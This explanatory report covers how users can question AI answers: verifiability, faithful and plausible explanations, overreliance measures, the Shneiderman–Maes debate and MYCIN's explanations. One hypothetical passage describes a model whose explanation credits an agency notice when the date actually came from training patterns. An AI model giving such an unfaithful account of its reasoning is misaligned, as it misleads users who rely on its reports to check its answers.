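# Explanations, sources and interfaces that let users question AI answers

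## What a user needs in order to question an AI answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate answers, drafts, recommendations and code in response to typed requests. Some of this output is wrong, and the errors usually read as smoothly as the rest. Providers, employers and teachers therefore tell people to check what they get. Whether people can do so is a question for several fields: human-computer interaction, which studies how people use software; explainable AI, which develops ways to explain a system's output; and older research on how people supervise automated machinery.

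In this report, an *AI suggestion* is any output that a user can accept, change or reject, such as an answer, a draft or a piece of code. *Scrutiny* means asking what supports a suggestion, checking it or disputing it. A user can scrutinize a suggestion and still miss an error.

### Five questions about one deadline

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when applications close, and it replies, "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." Biswas and Lin (2026) use this invented reply in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* to introduce a study of 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots. The reply mentions a notice but doesn't link to it. A user who is unsure about the reply could ask at least five different questions.

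| The user's question | What could answer it | In the deadline case |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | Evidence from outside the system | The agency's own web page, or a phone call to its office |
| Where does it say so? | A source the user can open | A link to the notice, ideally to the line with the date |
| How did you get there? | An explanation | "The date comes from a notice retrieved by web search" |
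| How sure are you? | An uncertainty display: a number, label or phrase for how likely the answer is to be wrong | A mark on the word "Friday" |
| What would change the answer? | A counterfactual: a statement of which change in the facts would change the output | "Renewals have a later deadline" |

People mix up these questions in conversation, and an answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to another. A chatbot that reports 95% confidence that the date is Friday has not shown where the agency says so. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, similarly distinguishes two ways to keep people from accepting wrong output. One is to get users to weigh the evidence themselves, and the other is to teach them about the system and its reliability through explanations or signs of certainty. The agency's notice and the answer to "is it true?" both lie outside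 the chatbot, while confidence and method are facts about the chatbot, from which the user has to infer whether the date is right.

### Disclosed, explained, verifiable

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines these terms slightly differently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it. Transparency can show them "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability "why", including what the output means for the user. For most purposes here, one term can cover both explainability and interpretability, since both provide reasons that a person can follow.

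A provider could disclose the model's version, the date its training data ends and that web search was switched off. This would make the system more transparent, but the applicant would still not know when to apply. NIST warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, though accuracy is hard to determine when a system is opaque.

*Verifiability* is how easily a given user can establish whether an answer is correct. It depends on the person as well as the output. An agency employee, for example, can confirm the deadline faster than an applicant can. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) describe it as a spectrum, from problems where no check is possible to problems that are hard to solve but quick to check. Verifiability is easily overlooked. The first of the four principles of explainable AI proposed by NIST (2021) requires a system to deliver "accompanying evidence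 or reasons", so a system could comply by giving reasons alone, with nothing for the user to check them against.

Two more of the 2021 principles require that users can understand an explanation and that the explanation correctly reflects the system's process. Researchers on language models call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it reports what produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive yet miss the computations that influenced the output. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, and the results can vary with the task and the model. Plausibility is much easier to test, because researchers can ask readers whether an explanation convinces them. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*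 (2024) argued that the way developers train language models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and that most evaluations of models' explanations of themselves test only plausibility.

An answer can be correct or incorrect regardless of whether its explanation is plausible or faithful. Suppose a model generated "Friday" because deadlines in its training text often fall on Fridays, but when the user asks, its explanation credits the notice. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and the date may still be right. If the model instead retrieved last year's notice and its explanation reports this, the explanation is faithful but the date is probably wrong. The user can then suspect the error because the explanation identifies the notice as last year's.

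Fok and Weld describe two traps of this kind. First, an answer can be plausible but wrong. For example, a system labels a film review positive and highlights the words that weighed most. The highlights look reasonable, but the reviewer concludes that the film was terrible. Second, an answer can be right for the wrong reason, and a user who notices the bad explanation may reject it. Even a user who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch. An unfaithful explanation can still help a user. If the model found its link only after writing "Friday", the link doesn't show where the model got the date, but an applicant who opens the agency's page and reads the date there has what they need.

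### Evidence suggested and evidence shown

Biswas and Lin call wording like "official notice" in the reply a *verification signifier*, language that suggests evidence without showing any. A link to the notice would be *material support*, something the user can open and inspect. A *verification pathway* is an action that could lead to support, such as following the link, accepting an offer to locate the notice, or sending a correction and waiting for the response.

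Links, pathways and signifiers each give the user less than they may seem to. A link allows inspection, but the page behind it may not contain the claim. A pathway may be circular, since a user who types "Are you sure?" is asking the system that produced the claim to confirm it. A model can generate a signifier such as "official notice" whether or not it has retrieved a notice. An auditor who gave signifiers and links equal credit would reward systems for sounding well sourced. This is the main practical reason Biswas and Lin give for counting them separately.

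The same framework distinguishes *checking* from *challenging* in what users do next. A user who asks "Where does it say that?" is checking, because they want grounds or confirmation and don't offer a different answer. A user who replies "The notice says Monday" is challenging. Both are forms of scrutiny, but a transcript of either doesn't show who was right about the date.

### Five conditions for effective scrutiny

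A link in the reply helps, but it isn't enough. To catch an error and have that make a difference, a user needs something to inspect, the knowledge to judge it, a check that takes no more time and effort than they can spare, a reason to check, and the power to act on what they find. This list combines two others from quite different fields of research.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person who supervises a high-risk AI system needs four things to reduce its risks. These are the power to change the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job. Fok and Weld take a second list from Laughlin and Adamopoulos, psychologists who studied how one member of a group convinces the rest that an answer is correct. The group needs a shared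 language or system of rules and sufficient information. Members who could not solve the problem must know enough to recognise a solution, and the member who has solved it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. With a chatbot, much of this last requirement shifts to the user, who has to find the time and motivation to check the answer.

In the deadline case, the applicant can do little without the notice or some other way to find out what the agency has said. They also have to understand the notice. If it sets one date for new applicants and another for renewals, someone unsure which group they belong to can read every word and still get the wrong date. Sterz and colleagues require only enough understanding to see the risk and know what would avert it.

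Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, describe users weighing the effort of checking an AI answer against the benefit. Opening one page takes a minute, but checking forty references in a literature review can take days, and few people will do that for a low-stakes draft. People rely on an AI more critically when a mistake would mean sending their boss an unprofessional email than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. Checking also takes attention. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders and the oversight fails however good the controls are.

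The applicant has the power to act with little effort, by applying earlier, but a clerk who spots the wrong date after the software has mailed it to ten thousand people may lack that power. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to give influence "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that by default ignores what the supervisor does. High stakes can justify a more demanding check, but the user still needs a source to check and controls that work.

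### Four outcomes, and why trust is a poor measure

To find out whether an interface helps, researchers need to count how often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. For example, if a chatbot gives 100 answers and 80 are right, a user might accept 72 of the 80 right ones and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right answers | 72 (appropriate) | 8 (underreliance) |
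| 20 wrong answers | 10 (overreliance) | 10 (appropriate) |

*Overreliance* is accepting a wrong suggestion, and *underreliance* is rejecting a right one. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting a right suggestion or rejecting a wrong one, which this user did in 82 decisions. Accepting everything would have produced 80 appropriate decisions. The user caught ten errors but rejected eight correct answers, for a net gain of two. Their final accuracy also depends on how they replaced the 18 answers they rejected. If fewer than eight of the replacements are right, they end up less accurate than if they had accepted everything. The usual goal is *complementary performance*, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

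If the chatbot then gets an explanation panel, the user might report in a survey that they trust it more, and accept 76 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Total acceptance rises from 82 to 91, which a product team might report as a success. But overreliance rises by half, from 10 wrong answers accepted to 15, and appropriate decisions fall from 82 to 81. The user has also become less discerning, because the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers has shrunk from 40 points (90% and 50%) to 20 (95% and 75%). A better panel might have led them to accept 76 right answers and only 6 wrong ones. Total acceptance would then have stayed at 82, so a measure of agreement would not have shown this large improvement.

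Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and either can change without the other. Raees and Papangelis note that people may put high trust in a system that happens to agree with them, or depend on one they distrust because they have no choice. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure distinguishes following good advice from following bad advice. All 22 studies also had a measure that does, because the review excluded studies without one, so such measures are presumably less common in the wider literature.

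One weakness of the four-cell table is that it counts a user as overreliant even if they already believed the deadline was Friday before they asked. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies a stricter scheme, which records the person's first answer and looks only at cases where exactly one of that answer and the advice is correct. Overreliance then means giving up a correct answer for wrong advice, and a user gets credit for relying on the AI only when they give up a wrong answer for correct advice. This isolates the influence of the advice, but people must commit to an answer before they see the AI's, and people who turn to a chatbot often don't have one yet.

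Fok and Weld object to any grading by outcome. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, it is sensible for the person to accept the AI's answer when unsure, yet in the table this counts as overreliance whenever the AI is wrong. They would call reliance appropriate when the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what the person knew. That seems a fairer way to judge someone's policy for relying on an AI. The cells remain useful for comparing two interfaces over many answers, where the aim is to find out whether one lets through more errors.

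### What generative output adds

Counting in this way requires an answer that is right or wrong and a moment when the user accepts or rejects it. Most of the experiments were designed to have both. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) observes that earlier studies of overreliance mainly used multiple-choice decisions. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), even the few studies that tested language models tended to ask participants whether factual statements were true or false.

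In ordinary use, a draft can be accurate in nine sentences and wrong in the tenth, and the user may keep its structure, cut a paragraph and argue with the rest over several turns. Ibrahim and colleagues describe someone choosing between two options who is persuaded by the model's argument but does not follow its recommendation. Agreement rates don't show whether that person relied on the model. Fluency also makes answers harder to judge, since a model generates invented content in the same confident prose as everything else, and readers can mistake polish for reliability.

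Often there is also no correct answer to compare with. In *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, Hossain and Nawmi (2026) argue that an essay offers no single recommendation to accept and no signal of correctness, so they measure styles of reliance instead. Their questionnaire, tested on 382 undergraduates, distinguishes, for instance, students who evaluate the output critically from those who hand the whole task to the AI. It records what students report about their habits but does not test whether they catch mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several other measures, including how much of the model's text remains in the final version, whether the user reached their goal, and how people respond to errors that researchers have planted. Planted errors come closest to measuring the four cells, because the researcher knows which claims are false.

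They also indicate how much of the simpler scheme still applies. A covering letter has no correct version, but it may state a deadline, a job title and a sum of money, each of which is right or wrong. For text like this, the unit to count is the claim, and a user may need to open a different source to check each one.

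## Human control or delegation: Shneiderman's debate with the advocates of automation

Checking a letter claim by claim takes time, and many people ask a chatbot for a letter because they don't have much time. Designers were arguing about this problem long before chatbots. Some want users to stay close enough to the work to see what is happening and correct it, while others would hand over whole tasks and have users set the aims and limits. In the best-known exchange, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, debated Pattie Maes, who ran the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Lab, at two conferences in 1997. They published the transcript as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

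### The 1997 debates

Shneiderman defended *direct manipulation*, his term for interfaces in which people see the things they are working on and act on them by pointing or dragging. They see the result at once and can undo it. Dragging a file into a folder is an everyday example. He demonstrated FilmFinder, which plots 1,500 films by year and popularity. When the user moves a slider for running time or picks a genre, the display updates within a tenth of a second.

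Shneiderman's most persuasive example was a plot of 4,700 young offenders, showing their ages and how many days officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases had taken much longer. The plot also showed yellow lines, which the team took for a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found young people from one county, brought in on the same day on the same narcotics charge. The lines reflected drug raids, which nobody had thought to ask about. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. He also argued that people who have an overview and can call up any detail feel in control, and can therefore take responsibility for their decisions.

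Shneiderman also valued predictability. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he argued that when software adapts itself to the user, even an occasional surprise does damage, because the user has to stop, work out what changed, and wonder what will change next. Pilots who don't understand what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off.

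Maes argued that people have to delegate once they have too much to handle. Twenty years earlier, she said, a typical computer had one professional user, who had put every file there personally. By 1997 computers gave access to the web, which had no overall structure and changed constantly, and most future users would be people who couldn't program a video recorder. Her lab was therefore building *software agents*, programs that learn a user's interests, keep running while the user does something else, and take the initiative. For instance, an agent in a marketplace called Kasbah could sell a second-hand U2 album. The owner would tell it to ask $12, accept no less than $9, and keep the price high until near the end of a two-month deadline.

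Maes argued that better interfaces wouldn't remove the need for agents, because there are some tasks people don't want to do. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would rather tell a mechanic what was wrong and let him decide how to fix it. Jaron Lanier, another critic of agents, had complained that they would make users stupid. Maes granted that this was partly true, since she would never learn about engines, but she preferred to learn about other things.

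Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title of their debate suggested. In her position statement for *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Maes had written that direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation". On stage, she called agents a complement to it. She said users would still need a good interface for what an agent failed to predict, and a way to bypass the agent. One of her slides added that users must understand what an agent does and where its limits are, and must never feel out of control. Shneiderman said he might have written that slide himself. In return, he conceded "half a point", accepting that software could adapt to any extent below the surface, as a car engine adjusts to temperature and fuel mixture, provided that pressing the pedal always did what the driver expected.

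Despite their goodwill, Shneiderman and Maes still disagreed about users' intentions and about responsibility for failures. Shneiderman doubted that software could infer what people want or do much with a vague statement of it. He also complained in his paper that advocates of agents usually avoided discussing who is responsible when agents fail, and that their designs rarely let users monitor the agent. Maes replied that people should take responsibility for their agents, and that she didn't see why the problem was specific to agents rather than software in general. Her reply seems to pass over the point about monitoring. People can reasonably take responsibility for an agent whose actions they can see, but Shneiderman's complaint was that they usually couldn't see them.

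Maes also limited her claim. When asked about medical systems and cockpits, she said she worked on problems where a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. This limit matters today because people use the same chatbot for film suggestions and for contracts.

### Horvitz's compromise

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft proposed a middle way in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a *mixed-initiative* system, either the person or the software can take the next step. The software decides whether to step in by weighing how likely the user is to want its help against the harm a mistake would do. His prototype, LookOut, read an email as the user opened it and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. It could then fill in a calendar entry, ask first, or do nothing.

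The reasoning is simple decision theory. In an example with invented numbers, acting gains 10 points if the user wants the action and loses 30 if they don't. Asking first gains 7 or loses 3, and doing nothing scores zero. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected value of acting is 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), and that of asking is 7*p* − 3(1 − *p*). The software should therefore do nothing when *p* is below 0.3, ask between 0.3 and 0.9, and act without asking above 0.9. If the action is sending a letter that can't be taken back, and sending an unwanted one loses 300 points, the threshold for acting without asking rises to 0.99.

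This makes delegation a matter of degree and gives a reason for where the line is drawn. But users can't see the probability or the costs, and if the software badly overestimates the probability, it will act when it should have asked. Horvitz's principles did include making it easy for users to call up or dismiss the service directly, which is part of what Shneiderman wanted.

### One axis or two

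Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation in 1978, in a study of the remote control of undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer decides, acts and ignores the person. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale by applying it separately to four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A complaints system could then be highly automated in collecting and sorting letters but leave the choice of remedy to a clerk.

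Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objected that every such scale treats control as something people lose as automation increases. He included his own textbooks in the criticism. He also read the four-stage version as pointing towards full automation, which seems unfair, because the paper that introduced it advised choosing each level by its effects on human performance and the consequences of errors. His criticism better fits how others used the scale. Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected", and the Society of Automotive Engineers adopted a similar scale for self-driving cars, with full autonomy as the highest level.

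Shneiderman's alternative has two axes, one for automation and one for human control. He illustrated the four quadrants with everyday devices and with four ways of giving a patient pain relief.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano. The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents another for 6–10 minutes | Digital camera, thermostat. The patient squeezes the trigger, and the pump uses sensors and machine learning to choose a safe dose |
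| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap, land mine. A drip delivers a fixed amount | Airbag, pacemaker. The pump chooses the doses from sensor data and the time of day |

Shneiderman recommends the top right of his chart, where human control and automation are both high, for complex, poorly understood tasks in varying conditions. Most of what people ask of a chatbot fits that description. He places airbags and piano playing elsewhere, since an airbag has to fire before anyone could approve it and people play the piano because they enjoy playing.

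Shneiderman argues that too much automation and too much human control are both dangerous. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers believed it couldn't fail, so the manual didn't mention it and pilots weren't trained to override it. To prevent excessive human control, he approves of devices that block users' actions. Reverse thrust on a jet engine won't engage until a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground, and a self-cleaning oven stays locked while it is above 600°F. These restrictions reduce what users can do, so "high control" in his sense can't simply mean more options.

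Shneiderman's elevator example shows how much remains undefined. He offers the elevator as a model of high control with high automation, because passengers choose a floor, a lit button confirms the choice, and a display shows progress. Elsewhere in the paper, however, elevator shafts are an example of the standardized settings where a task can move towards greater computer control. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a passenger fully controls the destination but has no control over the speed, the braking or which car comes. A single score for "control" has to average these, and it is unclear how.

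### Seeing the result before committing to it

Shneiderman addresses opaque automation mostly by letting people see and try things in advance. His design rules call for a continuous display of the objects and actions of interest, and for quick, small, reversible steps with feedback after each one. A phone camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically but shows the picture before the user takes it. If the camera focuses on a bush in front of a friend, the user can see that and tap the friend's face to refocus.

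An accident in 1997 shows what the preview adds. During the second debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the event with that camera, and almost all his pictures came out blurred because it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, usually a poster behind the speakers. In a sidebar to the transcript, Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat as its user, and possibly the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback. His explanation of what the camera had done was correct, but it came too late to save the pictures.

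His 2022 book *Human-Centered AI* draws the same contrast with a mortgage application. One screen shows a refusal and then a reason. The other has sliders for the amount, income and savings, so applicants can watch the outcome change and work out what would get them accepted. He still sees a place for explanations. In 1997 he said they should be available, and his ideal pain pump shows patients why it limits their doses. But he wants an interface clear enough that people seldom need them.

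Previews help most when users can spot errors by looking. Anyone can judge in a second whether a face is in focus. But a preview of a letter shows only its text, and rereading that won't reveal that a date is wrong. The reader would need to see where the date came from. FilmFinder and the plot of young offenders show the records themselves, which is more useful for this purpose than a preview of the output.

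### Tools or teammates

Shneiderman also objects to the words and pictures that designers use for AI. He wrote in 2020 that computers are not teammates or collaborators, and in *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) dismissed the familiar image of a human hand shaking a robot's as archaic and misguided. On the page that introduces his book, Shneiderman (2022) separates two aims of AI research, imitating people and building useful applications, and argues that designers make mistakes when they apply lessons from the first to the second. He prefers the term "supertools" to "teammates".

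Michael Muller, a researcher at IBM, argued the opposing case in a 2023 exchange, *On AI Anthropomorphism*. He granted that humanlike software had failed before, with Microsoft's Bob and animated paperclip as the standard examples. But his group had built a programming assistant that referred to itself as "I", and he reported that users found it extremely helpful and that none had mistaken it for anything more than a smart toaster. Shneiderman replied that machines shouldn't even be described as intelligent, and that he reserved words such as "think" and "know" for people.

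Shneiderman is partly concerned with who is responsible for the result. In a December 2025 New York Times article by Kashmir Hill, excerpted on FlowingData, he recalls ChatGPT responding in 2023 with an apology that it "won't be able to help". He would have preferred a message stating that OpenAI designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. With that wording, users would know which company made the decision and where to complain.

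Muller's observation doesn't settle whether the pronoun affects how carefully users check answers. A programmer can know that the assistant is a machine and still accept its faulty code. A direct test would give two groups the same wrong answers, worded in the first person for one group and impersonally for the other, and compare how many each group accepted.

Xu (2026) takes a position in between in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describing AI as "tool + collaborator" because current systems adapt and can start actions themselves, but insisting that people keep the leading role and ultimate authority. Xu also calls the critics' worries about losing control valid. The remaining dispute is therefore mainly about whether calling a system a teammate makes people less likely to take charge, rather than about who should be in charge.

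### Where the two sides stand now

Maes still believes in agents, but Shneiderman could agree with most of what she says about how they are built and used. In January 2025 she told Reece Rogers of WIRED, for *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, that the engineers building them were "extremely naive" about how people and computers interact. She said companies were optimizing the technology and neglecting the human side, and that misplaced confidence led people to trust answers they shouldn't. In a conversation the MIT Media Lab summarizes as *Mr. Maeda's Cozy AI Kitchen*, she says the goal should be tools that help people make better decisions.

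However, the case for letting software work out what users mean has become stronger. Jakob Nielsen, a usability specialist, predicted in 1993 that computers would move from obeying commands literally to interpreting what users want. In *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago* (2026), he observes that most prompts omit important details and that much of a language model's value comes from filling them in plausibly. This counts against Shneiderman's 1997 doubts about vague requests. Nielsen adds that the computer then takes on much of the responsibility for reacting correctly, which he calls a legal department's nightmare.

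Shneiderman's current proposal is that users type a request in natural language and then refine it on a control panel with buttons, menus and sliders. *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2026) describes a keynote he gave that March, partly in reply to Ryen White of Microsoft, who had argued that agents would relieve people of breaking a task into steps. According to Shneiderman, ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users never discover. A panel would show them, since people recognize an option more easily than they recall it. The AI could set the defaults and make recommendations.

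Chirag Shah, an information scientist who has written with White about agents, wrote to Shneiderman that calling AI "just a tool" was correct but might understate the stakes. A hammer doesn't change what its users believe they know or weaken their motivation to learn, and Shah thinks AI systems do both because companies deploy them as if they had agency. He suggested a competition to build a search interface that is measurably better for learning than an empty prompt box. The competition would fit Shneiderman's plea, at the end of his 1997 debate with Maes, for designers to study real users doing real tasks. His belief that control panels will turn experts into "SuperExperts" needs the same kind of study. He and Maes are due to debate again on 4 November 2026 at UIST, a conference on user interfaces, in a session listed as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents: The Debate Continues*.

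### One complaint in four quadrants

An ordinary office task shows what the framework can do for generated text. On 8 April a customer writes to a shop that a £40 kettle arrived broken, and asks for a refund. The shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery. According to the delivery record, the kettle arrived on 13 March, 26 days earlier, so the customer is entitled to a refund. If a language model misread the date as 3 March, it would count 36 days and treat the claim as too late.

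With little automation and little control, a program sends every customer the same acknowledgement, with a promise of a reply within five days. The message contains no claims about the kettle, so it can't get the date wrong, but it doesn't answer the complaint either.

A clerk working with high control and low automation opens the record, reads the date, writes the letter and issues the refund. The clerk may misread a date, and each letter may take ten minutes.

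With high automation and low control, the model takes seconds to read the complaint, apply the rule to the wrong date, and send a polite refusal. The shop learns of the error only if the customer writes back, which a customer who trusts the letter may not do.

A system in the top right takes more design work. It shows the draft next to the delivery record and highlights the deciding date in both. The clerk can correct the date, and changing it to 13 March also updates the letter and the remedy. The system sends nothing until the clerk confirms, and any refund over £100 needs a manager's approval. The clerk can catch the error in a few seconds by comparing the two dates.

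With only an "approve" button, the clerk would still formally have the final say on every letter, but in practice would often pass on whatever the model wrote. A clerk with 200 letters to approve in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. Reading a 300-word complaint and a 200-word reply takes two minutes at 250 words a minute. That leaves 24 seconds to find and read the delivery record, and no time for breaks.

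Shneiderman's control panel for ChatGPT doesn't solve this either. It lets users set goals, styles, tones and formats, so the clerk could make the refusal warmer or shorter, but the date would still be wrong. These settings give people control over what they ask for. The clerk also needs the delivery record to control whether the letter is true, and Shneiderman's displays of the 1990s are a better model for that than his panel.

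### Measuring control, and keeping it at scale

Shneiderman acknowledges that his two axes lack objective measures and calls for research to develop them. Automation seems easier to measure, as the share of steps that the system completes without the user. Control is harder, partly because he sometimes writes about having control and sometimes about feeling in control. He refers to users' "sense of control", and in his 1997 paper he praised control panels for conveying the sense of control that people expect. Someone can feel in control of a button that does nothing, which is the problem Sterz and colleagues meant by "pseudo-options". A behavioural test for the complaints desk could involve planting wrong dates in the drafts and recording how often clerks corrected them, how long this took, and whether the corrected letter was the one sent.

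Such a measure would also show whether the axes are as independent as the diagram suggests. Cameras and thermostats combine high automation with high control, but this doesn't prove that a system can do so when its output takes longer to check than to produce. If the shop's model writes 2,000 replies a day, each 200 words long, one person would need nearly 27 hours to read them all. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, asks what being in control can mean when no human can follow the work in detail.

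Shneiderman's closest answer is supervision from above. His ideal pain pump reports to a hospital control centre that monitors hundreds of devices and reviews their records, and he imagines regional centres managing traffic as air-traffic controllers do. For the shop, this could mean a supervisor who sets the refund rules, watches the refusal rate and reads a sample of letters. The supervisor would probably notice if the model misread a thousand dates but miss the case of the kettle. This arrangement is close to the one Maes described with her mechanic, where the customer gives up the details and judges the result. Shneiderman himself lists two further difficulties, that people lose skills they no longer use and that they struggle to stay vigilant when they seldom have to act. Lisanne Bainbridge had made similar points in "Ironies of Automation" (1983).

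Choosing the goal is enough in an elevator, because the passenger cares only about the floor and can see on arrival whether it is the right one. Kasbah's seller was in a similar position, with a minimum price and a deadline. It was not enough in the complaint, where the shop's goal was sound (refund anyone who writes within 30 days) but the letter still broke the rule because a fact was wrong.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that people should set a system's aims and keep the final say over crucial choices, with a real ability to reject or change the output. They sort tasks by risk. AI may decide alone on routine work, people must supervise tasks of moderate risk, and in high-risk work AI only supports a human decision. They class basic customer support as routine. That may be acceptable for a complaint about a £40 kettle, but the next complaint could come from someone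 whose kettle cracked and scalded a child, and somebody has to read that letter to know that it isn't routine.

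## Three views of what opens an answer to question: explanation, verification and deliberation

A clerk who reads every letter can still send a wrong one. In the kettle case, the wording of the refusal doesn't show that the model misread the delivery date. Researchers disagree about what the clerk needs. Some would give the clerk the system's reasons, because people can dispute a decision only if they know what it rests on. Others would give the clerk a quick way to check the result, whatever the system's reasons were. A third group thinks the clerk needs to think the case through, and that a finished draft discourages this.

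Most of these researchers accept part of what the others say, but the three views lead to different interfaces and different predictions about which interface would help a user catch the wrong date.

### Explanation: the system's reasons

The idea that a program should explain its advice is about fifty years old. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and how to treat it. It used if-then rules from experts, each with a number for how strongly the conclusion followed. Under one rule, if an organism was round and had a negative Gram stain (a standard laboratory test), there was strong evidence, rated 0.8, that it was *Neisseria*.

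Doctors could interrupt MYCIN with two commands, WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply. The rule needs four facts about the case, and MYCIN already has three. If the infection also began outside hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY moves one step up the chain of reasoning, and MYCIN replies that knowing the family will help to identify the organism. HOW moves down the chain. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established one of the three facts, it cites another rule. When the doctor asks about the Gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

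MYCIN could do this because it kept a record, called a history tree, of every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, including which condition had failed when a rule didn't apply. The reasons it printed were the rules it had used, so they were what researchers now call faithful. Doctors could also ask about conclusions it hadn't reached, such as why it had ruled out streptococcus.

The answer "You said so" supports this view, because a doctor who had typed in the wrong stain would find the mistake there and could correct it. Gorry, who led similar work at MIT, had written in 1973 that a program should identify its steps and facts so that an expert could correct them. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the MYCIN team, WHY grew out of a debugging command that displayed the current rule in programming code. The team realized that an English version would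 partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. In a later survey, 200 physicians rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a program of this kind. The retrospective also lists persuasion among the purposes of explaining, since doctors are responsible for acting on the advice and sometimes need convincing. When the advice is wrong, however, a persuasive explanation makes them more likely to follow it.

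MYCIN could explain its answers only by citing its rules. A doctor who doubted that catching an infection outside hospital suggested that family of bacteria could see the rule and its certainty factor of 0.8, but not why anyone believed it. The team called this missing justification "support knowledge". *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that the rules condense underlying models of disease, and that only those models can justify them.

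By the 2010s, researchers had many new ways to generate explanations, but the computer scientist Tim Miller thought they had little idea what people wanted from one. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He found that explanations are *contrastive*. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some other event, which he calls the foil. Explanations are also *selective*, because people pick one or two causes from many, and their biases affect the choice. Causes satisfy people better than probabilities do, and a good explainer takes account of what the listener already believes.

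The clerk wants to know why the letter refuses a refund instead of granting one. This is easier to answer than a request for every cause of the letter because, as *Explainable AI* (2017) notes, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, the explainer only has to understand the difference between the two cases. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that another philosopher, Ruben, doubts that causal explanations must be contrastive and thinks older theories could handle them even if they were. The practical advice to explain the difference still holds if Ruben is right, since a customer who expected a refund will want that comparison anyway.

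Selection is a bigger problem for scrutiny. "The claim arrived after the 30-day limit" is a good everyday explanation of the refusal because it is short, names a cause, and addresses the contrast the clerk has in mind. But it leaves out the delivery date, which is wrong. If it read "The claim arrived 36 days after delivery on 3 March", a clerk who remembered the delivery could object.

Large language models make it much harder to give faithful reasons because they have no equivalent of the history tree. Liao and Vaughan wrote in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) that no technique gave a complete picture of the knowledge in such a model or the reasoning behind its output, and that some methods that had looked promising could mislead. Companies also withheld details of how they built their models. A product might combine several models with a search engine and filters, and a change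 to any part could change the answers.

Liao and Vaughan responded by aiming for more than explanations of single answers. They define transparency as enabling people to form an appropriate understanding of what a system can do, where it fails, how it works and how to control its output. Explanations are one of four ways to achieve this, along with documenting the model, publishing evaluation results and communicating uncertainty. They also stress that people's needs differ. A novelist editing a chapter with a language model needs to know what it does well, while a public figure whom an AI search engine has misdescribed needs to know how to get the description changed.

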